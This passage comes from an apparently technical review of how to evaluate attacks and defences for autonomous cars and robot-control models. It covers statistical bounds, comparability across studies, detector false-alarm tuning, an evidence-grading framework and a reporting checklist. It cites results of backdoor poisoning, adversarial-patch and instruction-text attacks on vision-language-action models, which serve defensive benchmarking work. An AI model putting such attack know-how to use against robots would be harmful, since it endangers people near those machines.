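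Researchers can still use the driving score to compare models with earlier work. For a security test, they should also publish the route completion, the number of each kind of infraction and the impact speeds.

### What zero collisions prove

A defence that survives ten attacked runs without a collision may still crash often. If the true collision rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no collision in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

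*p*_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound, and for more than about 30 runs it is close to 3/*n*.

| Runs without a collision | Highest plausible collision rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |

The stop-sign attacks that caused no violations in ten runs at each speed fall in the first row. SpecGuard's 40 real missions without a crash, pooled across the drone and rover, give an upper bound of about 7% on the crash rate. The 20 missions on each vehicle are too few to rule out a crash rate of one in eight for that vehicle.

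The bound assumes independent runs. In a deterministic simulator, runs with identical settings give identical results, so the evaluator has to vary the starting position, traffic or onset. The bound also covers only the conditions tested, so 1,200 simulated runs in dry weather provide little evidence about how the system behaves in rain.

Small samples also make differences between defences uncertain. Under attack, the real arm succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with the defence and 5 of 20 without it. These results are compatible with true success rates of roughly 56% to 94% and 9% to 49%. The ranges don't overlap, so the defence almost certainly helped. But the 19 successes in 20 clean trials are compatible with a rate of 75% to nearly 100%, which overlaps with the defended range, so the trials can't show whether the defence restored normal performance or fell well short of it.

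### When the clean run already fails

An attack's effect is hard to measure on a robot that rarely succeeds even without the attack. Suppose a policy has a true success rate of 10%, and an evaluator runs 20 clean and 20 attacked trials. If the attack has no effect, the attacked robot will score higher than the clean one in about 39% of such experiments. If the attack halves the true rate to 5%, this will still happen in about 17%.

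Success rates in the middle of the range can mislead in the same way, though less often. On one group of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA with the defence succeeded in 65% of clean attempts and in 66% to 71% of attempts under each of eight attacks. The attacks are unlikely to have helped, because with 100 attempts each, chance alone typically moves such a figure by about 5 points. Attacks do sometimes raise a score, as happened with the overcautious driving model Interfuser. That result reveals a weakness in the clean model and should not count as robustness to attack.

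A low baseline also makes an attack look weak, because a policy that succeeds 10% of the time can lose at most 10 percentage points. Success rates can make a defence look useless too. In the study by Trinh and colleagues, a movement monitor flagged every attacked run of one model, but the model's success rate under attack stayed at 0% because the monitor could only stop the robot.

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum clean success rate, such as 50%, before running any attacks, and to report how many tasks fall below it. The evaluator should choose the tasks with one set of clean runs and measure the baseline with another. Otherwise, some tasks will pass the minimum by luck and score lower in later runs even without an attack, which will make the attack look stronger than it is.

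## Making results comparable across studies

The two studies that reported recovery rates of 93% and about 46% for DeLorean used different surroundings and landing tolerances, so the rates don't measure the same thing. Shen and colleagues argue that system-level results are comparable only if studies use the same scenario and calculate the metric the same way. Their example is braking distance, which differs enough between highways and local roads that it can change what an attack achieves.

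### What has to match

Two numbers are comparable only if the studies agree on eight conditions. Earlier examples show how much each condition can matter.

| Condition | Effect of a difference |
|---|---|
| Task and scenarios | The weakest steering noise caused no failures on a straight road but caused some while overtaking |
| Vehicle | The same stop-sign attack caused no violations with hard braking and 20% with gentler braking |
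| Software versions | ShapeShifter made a car run a stop sign at 10 mph, but not when the software also used a stored map |
| Attack set and strength | One robot model succeeded in 97.3%, 63.0% or none of its attempts, depending on the size of the image change |
| Onset times | A frozen traffic-light message was stuck on green or amber, depending on when the freeze began |
| False-alarm level | A robot guard seemed 24.6 points better than its rival, but did worse once both had similar false-alarm settings |
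| Number of runs | No violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of 26% |
| Success criterion | A drone that landed 15 m from its target failed with a 10 m tolerance but would have passed with 20 m |

Two studies can appear comparable when they aren't. Singh and colleagues warn that converting a scenario file for another simulator can change the order of events or how objects make contact, even if the file looks the same. A change in how the computer schedules its programs can also be mistaken for an improvement in the robot's software.

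Results can differ even within one study. In AttackVLA, Li, Zhao and colleagues report that BackdoorVLA succeeded against π0-fast in 48.2% of simulated attempts on average, but a later test of different poisoning rates gives 43.2% for what appears to be the same setting. For one group of tasks, the two figures are 56.7% and 43.3%. The differing figures may come from different training runs. A rival attack that scored 45% would look better or worse than BackdoorVLA depending on which figure its designers used for comparison.

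### Two detectors with different false-alarm rates

Suppose detector A has a latency of 0.3 seconds and raises a false alarm every 2 minutes, while detector B has a latency of 0.6 seconds and raises one every 10 hours. A is twice as fast but raises false alarms 300 times as often.

In the earlier CUSUM example, raising the threshold made the interval between false alarms about four times as long for each extra 0.1 seconds of latency. If A behaves the same way, it needs about 0.41 seconds more latency to reach a 10-hour interval, because the interval must grow about 300-fold and 4 to the power of 4.1 is about 300. With less noisy sensors, the interval might grow tenfold for each extra 0.1 seconds, and A would need only 0.25 seconds more.

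| | Latency at one false alarm every 2 minutes | Latency at one every 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A, if the interval grows fourfold per 0.1 s | 0.30 s | 0.71 s |
| A, if the interval grows tenfold per 0.1 s | 0.30 s | 0.55 s |
| B | Not measured | 0.60 s |

Detector A's published result fits both rows, so it doesn't show whether A is faster or slower than B. Comparing them requires tuning both detectors to the same interval and measuring them again.

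The detectors also have to be tested on the same attacks. Suppose both are CUSUM detectors, and the residuals exceeded the allowance for normal noise by 0.25 at each reading in A's test but by only 0.1 in B's. Under A's attack, B's sum would rise two and a half times as fast, and its latency would fall from 0.6 to about 0.24 seconds. At the 10-hour interval, B would then be faster than A in either case.

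The evaluator should measure both average intervals between false alarms on the same long, attack-free recordings. If false alarms occur at random, a detector must run for 30 hours without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its average interval is at least 10 hours.

The common interval should be one that an operator would accept, since the ranking may differ at another interval. The choice of detector also depends on the vehicle's deadline. In the earlier braking example, the car had 0.92 seconds to detect the attack when the hidden obstacle was 30 m away. If the published latencies held in that scenario, both detectors would be fast enough, and B would be the better choice because it raises false alarms less often. With the obstacle 20 m away, the deadline was 0.18 seconds, and both would be too slow.

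### How far the evidence supports a claim

A fair comparison in a simulator may still not support a claim about real vehicles. *AI Sandboxes* provides a method for checking whether it does. Singh and colleagues use "sandbox" for any controlled experiment, from a simulation to a supervised field trial, that limits the possible harm and records what happens.

Their template for a claim starts with the sandbox, the system under test, the assumptions, the ways of intervening in a run and the measurement method. Next come the property the system showed, the scenarios the team ran, and the uncertainty. Any claim about deployment comes last, and the evidence supports it only as far as the assumptions are justified. The assumptions cover fidelity, scenario coverage, what the logs can reveal, containment of harm, transfer to the real setting, and who reviews the evidence.

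A result for a hypothetical detector might read: "In CARLA 0.9.16, running in lockstep at 20 ticks a second, the detector raised an alarm within 0.5 simulated seconds in 183 of 200 attacked runs, or 91.5% (95% interval: 87% to 95%). The runs covered three attacks on two town maps. We reset the simulator after each run and timed alarms from the first altered image." Claiming that the detector would protect a real car would require more evidence.

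The framework grades that evidence on fifteen dimensions.

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Core evidence | Sensing and world fidelity; controllability (how freely the team can vary scenarios and attacks); observability (whether the logs can explain a failure); containment; reproducibility |
| Physical realism and integration | Scenario portability between tools; timing fidelity; network realism; actuator and plant realism; use of real software or hardware in the loop; sim-to-real transfer; attack and fault injection |
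| Scale and accountability | Scalability; openness to inspection; governance records, such as approvals and risk registers |

The reviewer grades each dimension as Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent for a particular claim. A fifth grade, Unclear, counts as Absent when the reviewer decides what the evidence supports. Singh and colleagues avoid numerical scores because these would imply a precision that the evidence rarely has.

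The reviewer then identifies the necessary dimensions, meaning those whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument for the claim. The claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade among them:

cap(claim) = the minimum grade over all necessary dimensions

In the paper's driving example, a planning system does well in CARLA, and someone concludes that it would be safe on city streets. The table shows the grades for this example next to invented grades for the claim that a detector tested only in CARLA would warn a real car of camera attacks in time.

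| Dimension | Driving example | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Strong | Strong: the team scripted every scene and attack |
| Reproducibility | Moderate if files or versions are missing | Strong: the team published code, versions and random seeds |
| Sensing and world fidelity | Moderate | Moderate: simulated camera images |
| Attack and fault injection | Not graded | Weak: three fixed attacks, none adaptive |
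| Timing fidelity | Weak | Weak: a desktop computer in lockstep |
| Sim-to-real transfer | Weak | Weak: no comparison with a real car |
| Cap | Weak | Weak |

Running another 10,000 simulated scenarios would not raise the detector's cap. Timing the detector on the car's own computer would remove one weakness, but its cap would stay at Weak until the attack tests and the transfer evidence also improved. The narrower claim about the 200 simulated runs can still be Strong if the records are complete, because it doesn't depend on how a real car behaves.

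Testing on real hardware doesn't remove the problem. In another of the paper's examples, a detector is tested on SWaT, a physical water-treatment testbed. The claim that it would protect a different plant is also capped at Weak, because that plant may have a different layout and face different attacks.

Defences that take over control also need to be graded separately. Singh and colleagues say that a verified safety layer can support a safety claim however well or badly the main model perceives its surroundings, but only if the layer doesn't depend on the same perception. A safety filter that uses the same camera images as the robot's main model would fail this condition.

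The researchers assigned the grades themselves, and another reviewer could grade the same evidence differently. They graded the driving example's transfer evidence Weak because it has no comparison with field data, but their own definition of Absent covers evidence that a claim needs but lacks. A strict reviewer could therefore set the cap at Absent. The cap is also too coarse to rank detectors, since most of those tested only in simulation would end up at Weak. It is more useful for showing a team what to measure next.

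### Shared platforms and released code

A shared platform could set many of these conditions in advance. In 2022, Hu and colleagues presented PASS as a prototype and called on other researchers to help build a uniform platform. Shen and colleagues planned to release all of the PASS code, collect attacks and defences from other groups into a benchmark, and run tests remotely for teams without the necessary hardware.

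PASS doesn't seem to have become the common benchmark its designers wanted. In June 2024, its project page still described a prototype. Autoware's *CES Community Demo #2* (2025) describes PASS as a modular framework for testing existing attacks at the system level, but researchers have since continued to design their own tests. In 2026, for example, Sahu and colleagues used a single 1.1 km CARLA route.

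For robot arms, AttackVLA comes closer by running nine kinds of attack on the same 40 LIBERO tasks and, where possible, on the same three models. Researchers had tested most of these attacks only on OpenVLA, and some were much weaker on the other two models. The printed patch TMA made OpenVLA fail every task but stopped SpatialVLA in only 54.7% of attempts and π0-fast in 24.8%. RoboGCG, which adds chosen text to the instruction, succeeded in 79.1% of attempts on OpenVLA, 6.9% on SpatialVLA and 0% on π0-fast.

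The scores are still not comparable across all nine attacks, because the definition of success varies. For some attacks, every failed task counts as a success for the attacker, so the score includes failures that would have happened anyway, as Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. On the hardest group of tasks, the UADA attack had a success rate of 82.8% against SpatialVLA. But versions of SpatialVLA trained with a backdoor failed 77% to 86% of these tasks even without the trigger. These are not the same models that UADA attacked, but the comparison suggests that UADA may have had almost no effect on these tasks.

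AttackVLA doesn't measure detection latency or false alarms, so researchers can't use it to rank attack detectors. Other recent projects also provide only part of what a comparison needs. The silent-watch benchmark by Wu and Rodriguez (2026) fixes a mission and five metrics but includes only one attack. MetAdv (2025) offers 33 attacks for CARLA, but its description contains no results that others could compare with their own.

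Without a shared benchmark, researchers depend on each other's code. Shen and colleagues found that code had been released for only 7 of 34 papers (20.6%) from security conferences, compared with over 50% of papers from computer vision and machine learning conferences. Security researchers don't seem unwilling to publish code, since it was released for 50% of the papers on speech recognition attacks at security conferences. A likelier reason for the low share is that many attacks on cars need special hardware. After one group published the details of its LiDAR experiments, others were able to reproduce and extend the work.

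This count covers papers from about 2017 to 2021, and there doesn't seem to be a newer one for the field. Some recent projects are more open, such as HackCar, whose design is published.

### One common score or several metrics

A common score makes defences easy to rank. It also limits selective reporting, because a researcher with ten metrics can emphasise whichever makes a defence look best. A buyer choosing one robot has to combine the evidence somehow, even without a common score.

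RISK-MAP, the method in *Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), rates a humanoid robot's security against 39 attacks and 35 defences. Three robots received scores from 39.9% to 79.5%. The severity of each attack is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A likely attack that causes a brief disruption (1.0 × 0.2) therefore gets the same severity as an unlikely one that causes a catastrophe (0.2 × 1.0). The likelihoods are also uncertain. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici report that no major attack on a humanoid robot has become public, so they have to rely partly on expert judgement to estimate them.

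A useless defence can also do well on a single score. In AttackVLA, a defence called Safe Prompting adds a protective instruction to the user's request. It reduced the success rate of the BackdoorVLA attack from 75.4% to 0%, but the robot also failed every normal task. A ranking by attack success alone would put this defence first. Similarly, in the silent-watch benchmark, the only listed defence setting that failed the mission had the lowest cost score.

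Separate metrics are the better choice for security tests because operators value outcomes, such as an early stop, differently. Five figures would cover most cases:

- the collision rate under attack
- mission success under attack
- mission success without an attack
- the share of attacks detected before the deadline at a fixed false-alarm interval
- the largest undetected deviation at the same interval

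To prevent selective reporting, researchers can publish all five metrics in every study and state before testing which one will decide the comparison. Anyone who wants a single score can then calculate it with their own weights.

### Tuning to the benchmark and ageing attacks

Researchers can tune their defences to a public benchmark without intending to cheat. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a detector on the same 100 attacks, and each version would detect 80% of such attacks in the long run. The best version will typically score about 87% by chance alone. If the team publishes that version, it will probably score only about 80% on new attacks.

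Singh and colleagues list this kind of gaming among the threats to an evaluation. Their remedies include hidden or changing scenarios, limits on the number of submissions, and independent retests. A large gap between the public and hidden scores suggests that a team has tuned its defence to the public set. But hidden scenarios make results harder to reproduce because outsiders can't rerun them. One compromise is to publish each hidden set after a year and replace it with a new one.

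Attacks also become outdated. A benchmark built around OpenVLA would have given TMA a perfect score but provided little information about its effect on π0-fast. A fixed set of attacks also can't include adaptive attacks on later defences. A benchmark therefore needs a second round in which outsiders attack each new defence with a fixed amount of time and computing power, much as teams did in the PASS hacking contests. When the organisers replace old attacks, they should rerun the earlier defences on the new set, so that readers can tell whether a lower score reflects a weaker defence or a harder test.

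### A reporting checklist

The checklist below lists what a study should publish so that others can compare their results with it. Several items cover questions that Singh and colleagues suggest reviewers ask, such as which scenarios the team deliberately left out and which interfaces it only simulated.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The property tested, any claim about real use, and the assumptions that connect them |
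| Vehicle or robot | Model, speed, braking or grip limits, and which parts were real |
| Software | Versions and settings of the simulator, renderer, driving software and learned models, with random seeds |
| Timing | Clock mode, step length, the computer used, and measured delay and jitter |
| Scenarios | Every scenario run, with reasons for any exclusions |
| Attack | The attacker's access and knowledge, the signal changed, and the size, shape and duration of the change |
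| Adaptive attack | What the attacker knew about the defence, and how many attempts they made |
| Onset | The planned time relative to an event, and the time of the first altered reading |
| Comparison runs | Results with and without the attack, each with and without the defence |
| False alarms | Average interval, hours of attack-free data, and whether the team also used that data for tuning |
| Detection | Share of attacks detected by the deadline, and median latency with misses included |
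| Undetected damage | Largest deviation without an alarm, at the same false-alarm interval |
| Safety impact | Collisions, impact speeds and smallest gaps, based on true positions |
| Mission success | Goal, tolerance, time limit and events that count as failure |
| Number of runs | Runs per setting, and the uncertainty of each rate |
| Interventions | Runs in which a person or a built-in safeguard stepped in, reported separately |
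| Released material | Code, configuration files, logs and a software model of the attack's effect |
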